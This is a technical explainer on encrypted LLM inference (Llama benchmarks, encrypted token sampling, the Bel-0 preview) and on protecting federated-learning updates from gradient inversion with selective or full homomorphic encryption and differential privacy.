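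Much of a long prompt may not be secret. Park and colleagues split the prompt into a public part, which the server reads and processes at normal speed, and a private part at the end, which the client encrypts. In Llama, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can compute them for the public part without encryption. Scoring an encrypted query against an unencrypted key takes much less computation than scoring it against an encrypted one.

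If the client encrypted all 4096 tokens, each head would compute 16.8 million scores between encrypted tokens. If it encrypts only the last 128, each head computes 16,384 of these scores, plus about half a million against readable keys.

In a 2026 talk, Park and colleagues described a user looking for a tea house in Taipei. The user and the model discuss the type of place in plaintext, and the user encrypts only the last message, which contains the street and the time. The server learns that someone wants a quiet, traditional tea house in Taipei, but not where they will be that afternoon. The hospital could likewise send its triage rules and some invented example cases in plaintext and encrypt the patient's note.

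This requires the user to decide each time what is sensitive. Also, if the server searches a database to help with the answer, it can base the search only on the public part. Once the model has given an encrypted answer, follow-up questions have to build on it, so the rest of the conversation belongs to the private part.

### Generating more than one token

The first pass through the model processes the prompt and produces one new token. To produce each later token, the server processes only the most recent one, because it has stored the keys and values of all the earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache.

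For Llama 3 8B, the cache grows by 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 kB in ordinary 16-bit form. With full slots and a 400-bit modulus, each encrypted number would take about 200 bytes, so each token would take 13 MB. A cache of 513 tokens would need 6.7 GB instead of 67 MB. The server also has to compare every new token with the whole cache, so each token takes a little more work than the last. When the cache outgrows the ciphertexts that hold it, the attention method has to change.

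The server then has to choose the next token. The model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has over 128,000 tokens in Llama 3, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The client could instead decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back encrypted, but that takes a round trip per token, and the scores can reveal the model's last layer.

According to Lim and colleagues, early systems had the server pick the most likely token under encryption, while newer ones draw a token at random, as ordinary chatbots do. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The server picks a random number, say 0.6, and compares it with the running totals 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. It marks each total above 0.6 with a 1 and the others with a 0, giving (0, 1, 1). It then subtracts from each entry the one before it, giving (0, 1, 0), which marks the second token. The probabilities,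 totals and marks stay encrypted, so the server knows the random number but not which token it selected. The server multiplies the marks by the model's table of token vectors to get the input for the next pass.

The comparisons are the hard part, because CKKS has to approximate a sudden jump with a smooth polynomial. If the random number falls very close to one of the totals, the marks may come out as, say, (0.4, 0.6, 0), and the next input is a blend of two tokens. Finding the most likely token takes even more comparisons, because a knockout tournament among 128,000 candidates has 17 rounds. Hyperion, one of the random methods, needs much less computation.

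### How accurate the encrypted model is

Researchers usually measure accuracy by perplexity. A perplexity of 5.5 means that the model is on average as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing between 5.5 equally likely ones. Park and colleagues simulated the errors of CKKS on unencrypted models:

| Model | No added errors | Errors of 2^-12 | Errors of 2^-11 | Errors of 2^-10 | Errors of 2^-9 |
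|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 5.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.13 | 6.13 | 6.14 | 6.15 | 6.33 |

Twelve bits of precision are therefore enough for both models, and Llama 3 is the more sensitive one.

Fan and colleagues found a higher tolerance for error, but in a less strict simulation. They added random errors of up to 0.0023, slightly more than 2^-9, to the outputs of certain functions and kept part of softmax at twelve bits. The perplexity of Llama 3 8B did not rise. Park and colleagues also simulated the errors from bootstrapping, rotation and encryption. A designer should rely on Park and colleagues' simulation when choosing the overall precision, and can use Fan and colleagues' method to find individual functions that tolerate larger errors.

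The limited tests on encrypted data agree with the simulations. You et al. decrypted the final internal values of Llama 3 8B after a 128-token prompt and found a relative error of about one part in 2,900. Guzelhan et al. lost between 0 and 1.5% accuracy on three language tasks with BERT-Tiny, a small version of BERT. Al Badawi, Alexandru et al. (2026) conclude in their survey *SoK* that careful polynomial approximations keep accuracy high for models from BERT-Tiny to Llama 3 8B.

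Perplexity is a less useful measure for long answers because it scores the model's prediction of each token in existing text, where a small error doesn't affect the tokens that follow. When the model generates text, one changed token can alter the rest of the answer, so a buyer should compare complete answers from the encrypted and unencrypted versions on the buyer's own kind of prompt.

### Comparing the timings

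Encrypted language models got much faster in a short time. *EncryptedLLM*, a 2025 conference paper by de Castro, Escudero and colleagues, reports an encrypted pass through GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that ran over 200 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. Better software from You et al. ran the same algorithm on one A100 in 24.6 seconds.

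The table gives the main published figures for Llama. The figures for three earlier research systems, NEXUS, MOAI and the first version of Cerium, come from Park and colleagues' paper. A dash means that the timing covers only the prompt.

| System | Model | Hardware | Encrypted tokens | Time to first token | Each further token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | Llama 3 8B | 4 A100 | 8 | 52 s per prompt token, averaged over a batch | – |
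| MOAI | Llama 3 8B | 1 A100 | 8 | 225 s | – |
| Cerium, first version | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100 | 128 | 295 s | – |
| Cerium, first version | Llama 3 8B | 8 B200 | 128 | 134 s | – |
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 2 7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Last 128 of 4096 | 85 s | 33 s |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 talk | Llama 2 7B | 8 RTX 5090 | 128 | 15 s | 1 s |
| Fan and colleagues, September 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 1 H100 | 128 | 366 s | – |
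| You and colleagues, November 2026 | Llama 3 8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 128 | 21.6 s | – |
| Bel-0, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200 | Up to 128 | Under 5 s | 0.6 s |

Several of these numbers don't measure the same thing.

NEXUS and MOAI pack many prompts into the same ciphertexts and report the average time per prompt. Packing helps someone who has hundreds of prompts ready at once, all under one key, but a user with one prompt waits for the whole batch. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports 7 seconds per input for BERT-Base on a single RTX 5090, averaged over 256 inputs, so the full batch takes half an hour.

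Park and colleagues' January figures are estimates. They timed one layer, which took 2.66 seconds for the prompt and 1.03 seconds for a further token, and multiplied by the model's 32 layers. The totals exclude the time needed to choose the token. The slides from their talk list no method for that step either, so the talk's figure of one second per token may also exclude it. The slides are also unclear about which model was used, since the title names Llama 2 7B and the architecture page names Llama 3 8B. This hardly matters for speed, because one layer of either model took almost the same time in January.

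Hardware accounts for much of the differences in running time. You et al. ran the same program on five kinds of GPU. A Llama prompt took 157 seconds on a single A100, 133 on an RTX 4090, 95 on an H100 and 85 on an RTX PRO 6000.

Speed figures also go out of date quickly. In their talk, Park and colleagues compared their 15 seconds with Cerium's 134 and reported a ninefold gain. But You and colleagues later ran Cerium's public code on eight H100s at 1.9 seconds per layer, or about 60 seconds for all 32 layers. Cerium's first version took 295 seconds on the same number and type of GPU. With automatic planning, You and colleagues' own system was up to 1.24 times as fast as Cerium on identical hardware. This gain is more reliable than those suggested by comparing rows of the table, and much smaller than any of them.

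### Checking claims to be first or fastest

Announcements in this field often claim a first. To judge one, it helps to ask:

- Did the client encrypt the whole prompt, or only the end of it?
- Did the server run all the layers, or time one and multiply?
- Did the system produce a whole answer, or only process the prompt?
- Who chose each token, and was it still encrypted at that point?
- Is it the original model, or one that the researchers changed and retrained?
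- Is the time for one prompt, or an average over a batch?

A survey by Al Badawi and colleagues counts 20 CKKS systems that ran a language model of up to eight billion weights from start to finish. Only a fifth of the implementations they surveyed run a standard model on a fully encrypted prompt without retraining the model or replacing parts of it. Powerformer, by contrast, replaced parts of BERT-Base with functions that are faster to compute under encryption, and had to retrain the model. Powerformer ran in 344 seconds, while Tricycle kept the original functions and took about 100, so changing the model doesn't guarantee a faster system.

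Fan and colleagues describe Themis as, to their knowledge, the first open-source implementation of Llama 3 under GPU-accelerated CKKS. It encrypts all 128 prompt tokens and runs all 32 layers, but it generates no text. Cerium's Llama 3 code is also public, so the claim depends on which group released its code first.

Belfort makes the boldest claims. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) calls Bel-0 the first large language model that runs entirely on encrypted data. Bel-0 does well on the tests above. According to *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026), the client encrypts the whole prompt, and the server runs all 32 layers with the original weights and chooses the next token under encryption. *Cachemir* (2026) had tackled encrypted text generation with a KV cache nine months earlier. But Lim and colleagues wrote in 2026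 that nobody had yet combined the cache, the choice of token and the lookup of its vector in one system without the client's help. If Bel-0 does all three, it is probably the first. It is also unusual in letting anyone try it.

De Poorter's claim about speed is weaker. The announcement says that Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes, but doesn't name any. That understates Bel-0's advantage over Park and colleagues' January system, which takes 33 seconds per token. But Bel-0 is less than twice as fast as the one second per token reported in their talk, and it runs on GPUs that cost far more. Belfort's technology chief says in the same announcement that Bel-0 is the first to exceed one token per second, which is only just consistent with the published figures.

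### Bel-0 in practice

Belfort released the preview on 30 November 2026. The preview runs Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, on eight B200 GPUs. It starts to answer within five seconds, then generates two tokens per second according to the announcement, or 1.7 according to Belfort's page on the preview's limits.

A prompt can use at most 128 of the 513 total tokens, or roughly 100 English words. Each conversation consists of one question and one answer, since a follow-up would have to include the encrypted history. Belfort says a longer context would require splitting the prompt and the cache over several ciphertexts, making attention work across all of them, and retuning the precision of the calculation, which suits only the current length.

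Belfort recommends the system for work that can wait, such as classifying documents, extracting fields or summarising records overnight. The hospital could use it to sort notes by urgency, with a one-word answer for each. The preview handles one request at a time, so at five seconds per note it would get through about 5,800 notes in eight hours. But each note and its instructions have to fit into 100 words, and few discharge notes are that short. Summarising records that short is also of little use.

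The preview also doesn't provide the privacy that its announcement describes. De Poorter writes that "only the user holds the key to read the answer", so that neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see the data. But the preview's users all share one published key, so Belfort, the cloud provider, or an intruder who copied the traffic on the server could decrypt every prompt and answer.

Belfort discloses this, but the top of its *Encrypted chat* page invites visitors to "try a sensitive question", suggests lab results and named clients as topics, and tells them that only they can read the answer. Further down, the page asks them not to submit real sensitive data, so someone who reads only the top could easily type in a real diagnosis.

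If each client had its own keys, it would have to upload 45 GB of evaluation keys once, which would take five hours at 20 megabits per second or six minutes on a gigabit line. A hospital could accept that, but it would put off most people who just want to ask a question. Belfort says future releases will generate a separate key on each user's or organisation's own device.

Even with separate keys, the client would have to trust that the server ran Llama 3.1 8B and not some other model. Because the weights are public, anyone can do a rough check for now by sending harmless prompts to both the server and an unencrypted copy and comparing the quality of the answers.

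Belfort plans to serve several users at once in 2027. It also plans two successors, Bel-1 with 27 billion weights and Bel-2 with 70 billion. Bel-1, due in 2027, will be designed for encrypted computing from the start. Because it would no longer be a standard model, clients could compare it with a public copy only if Belfort published its weights.

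## Find out what model updates reveal and how much of them to encrypt

In federated learning, a client sends the server only an update to the model's weights, but that update can reveal information about the client's data. The client calculates the update from its data, and the server has almost all the other inputs to that calculation.

To make an update, the client computes a gradient, which gives how much the model's error on the client's examples would rise if each weight rose slightly. The client then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The server sent out the old weights and knows the model's design, so the examples are the main unknown. Gradient inversion means working backwards from the update to the examples.

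### Dividing one gradient by another

Some updates reveal the training data exactly. For example, a neuron in a linear layer might have the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If the error rises by s per unit increase in the output, the gradient for b is s, because raising b raises the output by the same amount. Raising w₁ raises the output x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is s·x₁. Similarly, the gradient for w₂ is s·x₂. Dividing either weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels s and leaves that weight's input.

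Suppose the client trains on one example, (0.2, 0.9), and the bias gradient is −0.5. The weight gradients are then −0.1 and −0.45. The server recovers the example by computing −0.1/−0.5 = 0.2 and −0.45/−0.5 = 0.9. Sending weight changes instead of gradients doesn't help. With a step size of 0.1, the client would send 0.01, 0.045 and 0.05, which have the same ratios.

The division no longer recovers an example if the client trains on two. Suppose the second example is (0.6, 0.1) and has a bias gradient of −0.3, so its weight gradients are −0.18 and −0.03. The client adds these to the first example's gradients and sends weight gradients of −0.28 and −0.48 and a bias gradient of −0.8. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives (0.35, 0.6), a blend that matches neither example.

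*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that recovering an example exactly requires a neuron that only that example activates. In networks that use ReLU, as many do, an example adds nothing to the gradient of a neuron that outputs zero for it. In a wide layer, a few neurons may respond to only one example in the batch, which lets an attacker recover that example's input to the layer exactly. This input is the original record if the layer comes first in the network, as it often does in models of patient records, but only internal values if the layer is deeper.

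### Searching for data that fit the gradient

Image models usually start with other kinds of layer, so attackers search for the input instead. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in 2019 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker starts with random noise in place of the image and a random label, and computes the gradient that this fake example would produce. It measures how far this is from the client's real gradient, adjusts the fake example to reduce the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, it looks for the x and y that minimise

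distance(gradient(x, y), client's gradient) + λ · R(x)

The 2019 attack used Euclidean distance and omitted R, the penalty for implausible inputs. Geiping and colleagues improved it in 2020 by comparing the directions of the two gradients and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Later attackers often work out the label from the gradient first, which makes the search easier. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues point out in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) that the objective has barely changed since 2019 and that the original demonstration used a small, simple network.

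The search can't work if many inputs give the same gradient. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, prove that this happens whenever the batch contains more numbers than the gradient. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 numbers and ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11.7 million weights, so a batch of 78 images can't be recovered exactly. In practice the attacks fail on much smaller batches.

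### How strong the attacks are under realistic conditions

Researchers began to doubt these attacks soon after they appeared. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that some of them relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. The newer studies support this finding, at least for images.

Many demonstrations assume that the client takes one training step and sends the exact gradient. Real clients usually take many steps, and the server sees only the total change. Du and colleagues measured how this affects a search-based attack, using a score for how different two images look. Identical images score 0, and they treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

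| Local steps before sending | Batch of 4 images (CIFAR-10) | Batch of 8 images (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

A hospital with 5,000 records that trains on 32 at a time takes 157 steps to go through its data once. Du and colleagues also found that the attacks work only early in training, and work best on images smaller than 64×64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Even a fairly good reconstruction can miss the private information. In their tests, attackers recovered the outline of a clock but not the time on it.

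How much an update reveals also depends on the model. Guo and colleagues got worse reconstructions from one image on ResNet-50 than from 64 images on the smaller ResNet-18. Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern image classifiers with one full-size image each and gave the attacker the correct label. Only Swin-T leaked a recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. Moving the normalisation step from before the convolution to after it was enough to stop a ResNet-18 from leaking images.

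These results don't show that every system is safe. Valadi and colleagues tried a single target image per setting and excluded attackers who already have a good model of what the data look like. They also warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the ones that leaked. A server can also collect updates from the same client for months, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate leakage over several rounds.

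Text is easier to recover than images in one respect, because it comes from a finite list of tokens. DAGER, a 2024 attack by Petrov and colleagues, exploits this. The gradient of an attention matrix is a sum of the vectors of the tokens in the batch, each multiplied by an error signal. The server knows the vector of every token in the vocabulary, so it can test which ones could have contributed to the sum. Petrov and colleagues report recovering batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. Du and colleagues consider the threat to language models limited, but they tested only images.

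Participants often fine-tune a large model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one, so the update is much smaller. Guo and colleagues attacked such updates and recovered small images but not full-size ones. They didn't test text, so a group that fine-tunes a language model on private documents should assume that the server can read some of them from unencrypted updates.

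Regulators have to make decisions based on this evidence. In a Swedish pilot described by Valadi and colleagues, two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded in 2023 that the weights might expose one participant's data to another, and the providers did not extend the project. Their model used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results on images wouldn't have settled whether its weights exposed that data.

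### A server that plants a trap in the model

All of these attackers follow the protocol, but a malicious server can learn far more by changing the model before sending it out. In the Robbing the Fed attack, the server inserts a linear layer at the front of the model, in which each neuron responds only to inputs brighter than its cutoff. The server sets up the next layer so that each example sends the same error signal to every neuron it activates.

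The two earlier examples, (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1), have averages of 0.55 and 0.35. A neuron with a cutoff of 0.3 responds to both and returns the blended gradients −0.28, −0.48 and −0.8. A neuron with a cutoff of 0.5 responds only to the first and returns −0.1, −0.45 and −0.5. Dividing the first two of these numbers by the third gives (0.2, 0.9). Subtracting this neuron's gradients from the blended ones leaves −0.18, −0.03 and −0.3, and the same division gives (0.6, 0.1), so the server recovers both examples.

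With 1000 such neurons and batches of 64 images, Guo and colleagues recovered at least 60 of the 64. But the added neurons are easy to notice because, for full-size images, 1000 of them need about 150 million extra weights in front of a network that has fewer than 12 million. Other attacks keep the network's design and change only its weights, so that all but one example in the batch produce almost no gradient.

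Clients can check for both kinds. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2025) look for statistically improbable weights and for odd behaviour of the loss and gradients during training, and report that this catches even attacks designed to be stealthy. *Hear No Evil* (2025) tests the weights before training starts and concludes that malicious servers don't seriously threaten practical systems that use such a detector. That conclusion applies only to known attacks and to clients that run the check.

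Encrypting the whole update also defeats these traps as long as the server never sees a decrypted result. The protection is weaker if a client passes the decrypted average to the server. In an attack called LOKI, for example, the server gives each client a differently altered model so that the clients' contributions stay separable after they are added up.

### Encrypting only the sensitive weights

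Encrypting a full update of a million values increases its size from 4 MB to 30 MB in the lattice setting with N = 4096 from the comparison with Paillier. Selective encryption reduces this increase by encrypting only the weights whose gradients reveal the most.

Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FedML-HE*, do it in three steps:

1. Each client scores every weight by how strongly its gradient reacts to a change in the true label, averaged over some of the client's data. It encrypts the scores and sends them to the server.
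2. The server adds up the encrypted scores. The weights with the highest totals, for example the top 10%, form a mask that all clients share.
3. In every round, the clients encrypt the weights in the mask and send the others in plaintext. The server averages both parts.

FedML-HE reports that encrypting only the most sensitive parameters cuts the overhead about tenfold for ResNet-50 and up to fortyfold for BERT. Traffic alone can't shrink that much in the N = 4096 setting, because the unencrypted parameters still have to be sent. With 10% encrypted, a million values take 6.6 MB instead of 30 MB.

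In their tests, encrypting the top 10% of weights stopped the 2019 attack on a small image network, while a random selection had to cover 42.5% to do the same. For text, encrypting the top 30% of BERT's weights protected better than encrypting a random 75%. They recommend encrypting the top 30% of weights plus the first and last layers.

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, tested this choice of weights against newer attacks, including DAGER and LAMP, which searches for text that fits the gradient. They compared FedML-HE's scores with the simpler rule of encrypting the largest gradients. The table gives the smallest share each rule had to encrypt to reach their target. For text, the target was a word-overlap score of at most 0.2 between the recovered and original sentences.

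| Attack and model | FedML-HE's scores | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Image search, two small networks | 30% | 20% |
| LAMP, BERT | Never reached | 40% |
| LAMP, GPT-2, first dataset | Never reached | 10% |
| LAMP, GPT-2, second dataset | 60% | 10% |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 0.5% or less | 1% |

DAGER is a powerful attack, but it needs a few particular gradients intact. LAMP can still work when much more of the update is encrypted. When Gu and colleagues encrypted all of GPT-2's attention layers, 23% of the model, LAMP still reached a word overlap of 0.71. The client already has the gradients, whereas FedML-HE's scores took about 45 minutes to compute for GPT-2, even in an approximate form.

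The tests are small, with five sentences per dataset for LAMP, and they use a batch size of one, which favours the attacker. A target of 0.2 still allows some words to leak. But the tests are enough to show that encrypting 30%, as in FedML-HE, is not a safe default for text.

Encrypting the largest gradients is harder than it looks from the table. The largest gradients differ between clients and change from round to round. *SelectiveShield* (2025) points out that the server can only add the encrypted parts correctly if all clients use the same mask. The clients would have to agree on this mask under encryption, and a mask that closely follows one client's gradients would reveal something about that client's data.

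The theory doesn't provide a guarantee either. Jin and colleagues calculate that encrypting the most sensitive fraction p leaves (1 − p)² times the original privacy loss, so encrypting 10% leaves 81% of the loss and encrypting 30% leaves 49%. The calculation also assumes that clients add random noise to everything they send in plaintext. This noise is optional in FedML-HE, and the formula gives no guarantee without it.

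Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, derive a minimum reconstruction error that depends on the share encrypted and the model's complexity. They also cite an earlier bound for two-layer networks, in which hiding a share p of the gradient raises the attacker's minimum error by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Hiding 10% raises it by 11%, and hiding 90% tenfold. This bound is proportional to the noise on the gradient, so it is zero without noise.

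Selective encryption is only known to protect against attacks that have already been tried. The server could store the unencrypted part of each update and run a better attack on it later.

### Sending less and encrypting all of it

Participants can also shrink the update and encrypt all of it, instead of encrypting part of a large one. If LoRA adds matrices of width 8 beside two of the large matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, fine-tuning trains 4.2 million values. Encrypted at 30 bytes each, they take 126 MB. Updating the whole model and encrypting 10% of it would take about 46 GB and leave 90% readable.

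*DictPFL* (Xue, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) represents each weight matrix as W₀ + D·T, where W₀ holds the original weights and D is a fixed "dictionary" that every client has. The clients train only the small table T. For a 768×768 matrix and a dictionary of four columns, T has 3,072 entries, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

Clients then prune T, leaving out entries that have almost stopped changing. They can't each choose their own entries, because if one client packs positions 1 and 3 into its ciphertext and another packs positions 1 and 4, the server adds position 3 to position 4 and can't detect the mismatch. DictPFL bases the choice on the past averaged gradients, which all clients have already decrypted. By default, a client drops an entry whose gradient was among the smallest 70% in each of the last three rounds. Clients occasionally use a shared random seed to bring back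 dropped entries, along with the changes that have built up locally in the meantime, in case those entries matter again.

Compared with encrypting the full update, DictPFL cut traffic by a factor of 402 to 748 and training time by a factor of 28 to 65. Training took less than twice as long as it did without encryption. Accuracy on images of diabetic eye disease was 82.0%, compared with 82.7% for the fully encrypted model. Most of these tests had three clients.

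The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The baseline retrains the entire model, so much of the saving comes from fine-tuning fewer values, which LoRA also provides. The encryption settings are also larger than needed for adding up updates, with N = 65,536, a 1555-bit modulus and room for 12 multiplications in a row. A ciphertext that used the full modulus would take about 780 bytes per value instead of 30. Smaller settings would speed up the baseline and reduce the gain in training time.

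Xue and colleagues' own attack on FedML-HE is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. With 30% of the gradients in plaintext, they recovered images with up to 23% similarity to the originals, well within the range that Gu and colleagues count as protected. The better argument for DictPFL is that it doesn't depend on estimating which weights are sensitive, because the server receives only ciphertexts and clients keep whatever they leave unencrypted.

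For most groups of hospitals or banks, the sensible default is to fine-tune a small part of the model and encrypt the whole update. Selective encryption makes sense only if the clients must train the whole model, find it impractical to encrypt the full update, and accept protection without a security proof.

### What the decrypted average reveals

Jin and colleagues prove that encrypted parameters reveal nothing, and express this as differential privacy with ε = 0. The proof applies only to people without the decryption key. In FedML-HE, every client decrypts the average, which depends on everyone's data.

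Averaging doesn't hide two clients' updates from each other. If one hospital sent 0.1 for some weight and the average is 0.3, it can work out that the other sent 0.5. Encryption would have kept the two Swedish providers' updates from a server, but not from each other. With ten hospitals, each one learns the sum of the other nine updates, and nine that cooperate can work out the tenth hospital's update. A larger group makes gradient inversion harder, but a neuron that only one patient's record activates still exposes that record. The finished model can also reveal who was in the training data, as with the membership inference attacks on encrypted services.

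Better encryption can't fix this, since the clients are supposed to receive the average. Differential privacy, which also weakens membership inference, limits what the average itself can reveal. With the allowance for failure δ included, a training method M has to satisfy, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ

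The clients first limit the length of each contribution, which is called clipping. For example, clipping the update (3, 4), which has length 5, to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The clients then add enough random noise to hide any contribution up to the length limit.

How much the noise harms the model depends on how many contributions share it. Suppose the sum of all updates gets noise with a standard deviation of 1. In an update with a million values and length 1, a typical value is 0.001. With ten clients, the noise in the average is 0.1, a hundred times larger than a typical value. With 10,000 clients, it is 0.0001, a tenth of a typical value. Ten hospitals can't hide a whole hospital's contribution this way without ruining the model, but they can hide individual patients. If each hospital clips the gradient of every record and uses 500 records per step, 5,000 records share the noise, and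 the noise in the average falls to 0.0002.

HE also lets clients add less noise. Without encryption, a client that doesn't trust the server has to add noise with the full standard deviation of 1 to its own update, and the sum of ten such updates has about 3.2 times as much noise as it needs. If the server sees only ciphertexts, each of the ten clients can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the decrypted sum still has the full 1. Two clients who cooperate can subtract their own noise, which leaves 0.89, so each client should add slightly more than 0.32.

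The privacy loss also grows with every round in which the clients decrypt a new average. Under the simplest accounting rule, 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, which would let an attacker go from 50% to 99.995% certain that a patient was in the data. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the clients still need to choose the number of rounds and the amount of noise together before training starts.

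## Add up encrypted model updates in federated learning

Clients that encrypt their whole updates still need the average of those updates. The aggregator's part is easy because it only has to add. The clients have to convert fractions into whole numbers that still give the right result when added. They also have to decide who can decrypt, which determines how much privacy they get.

### One training round with Paillier

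Suppose three hospitals share a Paillier key. One of them generated it and sent it to the other two over a channel that the aggregator can't read. Every round then goes like this:

1. Each hospital trains the current model on its own records and computes its update.
2. It clips every value to a range the hospitals have agreed on, here −1 to 1.
3. It quantises the clipped values, turning them into whole numbers on a coarse scale. Here it adds 1, multiplies by 100 and rounds, which gives numbers from 0 to 200.
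4. It packs several of these into one long number.
5. It encrypts the long number and sends the ciphertext to the aggregator.
6. The aggregator multiplies the three ciphertexts modulo n² and returns the product.
7. Each hospital decrypts the product, splits it into separate sums, and rescales each sum by dividing it by 3 · 100 and subtracting 1. It adds the resulting averages to the model.

With two weights and three decimal digits for each, the numbers look like this:

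| Hospital | Update | Quantised | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, −0.20 | 150, 80 | 150,080 |
| B | 0.12, 1.40 | 112, 200 | 112,200 |
| C | −0.32, 0.10 | 68, 110 | 68,110 |
| Sum | | 330, 390 | 330,390 |

The hospitals decrypt the total, 330,390, and split it into 330 and 390, which rescale to averages of 0.10 and 0.30. The true averages are 0.10 and 0.43. The second decrypted average is too low because hospital B had to clip 1.40 to 1.

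Each field has to be wide enough for the largest possible sum. A three-digit field holds up to 999, so it is safe for four hospitals that each send at most 200. Five hospitals could reach 1000, which would carry a 1 into the neighbouring value without an error message.

The clipping range affects how much precision the updates keep. If a typical value is about 0.001, steps of 0.01 round nearly all values to zero. A range of −0.01 to 0.01 gives steps of 0.0001 but clips more of the large values. All clients have to use the same range, so they must fix it before anyone has seen the new updates. They can set it for each layer from the last decrypted average.

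### Packing, and what BatchCrypt gained

Paillier encryption is impractical for model updates without packing, which puts several weights in one ciphertext. With a 2048-bit key, a ciphertext takes 512 bytes, even when it holds only one 4-byte weight. In *Efficient Federated Learning with Low-Rank Updates under Homomorphic Encryption*, Ahmed, Alsharkawy and colleagues (2026) put the upload time for one encrypted ResNet-18 model at nearly 45 minutes on a 2 MB/s connection, compared with 22 seconds unencrypted.

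Packing puts many weights in one ciphertext. An 8-bit value is at most 255, so the sum over 100 clients is at most 25,500, which fits in a 16-bit field (up to 65,535). The plaintext has to stay below n, which leaves 2047 usable bits, enough for 127 fields. Each weight then takes 512/127, or about 4 bytes, the same as an unencrypted weight at full precision. A million weights need 7,875 ciphertexts, which take about 4 MB instead of 512 MB.

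Moving to the safer 3072-bit key adds no traffic, because each ciphertext grows to 768 bytes but also holds more values (191). However, encryption takes up to 3.4 times as long per ciphertext, or about 2.2 times as long per value.

Clients often want a hospital with more records to count for more. Each client can multiply its whole numbers by a weight before packing them, but this requires larger fields. With weights from 1 to 100 and 100 clients, each field needs 22 bits, so 93 values fit instead of 127.

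*BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) made this combination of clipping, quantising and packing practical, cutting traffic by up to 101 times while losing less than 1% in accuracy. That is roughly the largest reduction the arithmetic allows, so better packing would add little. Ahmed and colleagues point out that its clients send a gradient after every training step. A client with 5,000 images and batches of 64 would upload 78 times in one pass through its data, whereas most current systems send a single update.

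### The same round with CKKS or BFV

With CKKS, clients can skip the separate quantising and packing steps because the scheme's encoding handles both. The aggregator adds ciphertexts instead of multiplying them. BFV also works, but clients still have to quantise.

The parameters can be small because adding uses no levels, but many published systems choose larger ones than they need. Ahmed and colleagues use N = 8192 and a 200-bit modulus, which takes up to 100 bytes per value, compared with 30 bytes for N = 4096 and a 60-bit modulus.

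Clients can halve the upload by writing values into the polynomial's coefficients instead of into slots. Slots are useful for multiplying, but coefficients add just as well, and there are twice as many of them. Clients can halve the upload again by encrypting with the secret key and sending a seed in place of the random half of the ciphertext. If the clients share one key, each needs its own seed, because the aggregator could subtract two ciphertexts with the same key and random half and learn roughly the difference between their messages.

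For ResNet-18, with 11.7 million weights, one upload comes to:

| Format | Bytes per value | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, 32-bit | 4 | 47 MB |
| Paillier, one value per ciphertext | 512 | 6 GB |
| Paillier, 127 packed 8-bit values | 4 | 47 MB |
| CKKS, N = 8192, 200-bit modulus | up to 100 | 1.2 GB |
| CKKS, N = 4096, 60-bit modulus, slots | 30 | 351 MB |
| The same with values in coefficients | 15 | 176 MB |
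| The same with a seed | 7.5 | 88 MB |

Packed Paillier is the smallest, but its values have only 8 bits of precision, and it wouldn't withstand a large quantum computer.

Pack, a 2024 system by Ahmed and colleagues, shrinks the modulus further and cuts the CKKS upload by 63%. The rounding errors can then stop training from converging, so clients have to train small correction models and occasionally send full-size ciphertexts.

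### Who holds the secret key

In the Paillier example, every hospital has the same secret key, which is the simplest and fastest arrangement. But if one hospital cooperates with the aggregator, which has everyone's ciphertexts, the two can read every update from every round.

An intruder who breaks into the aggregator and one hospital gets the same result without any collusion. If one of the hospitals hosts the aggregator, as may well happen in a small group, that hospital has both the decryption key and the other hospitals' encrypted updates from the start.

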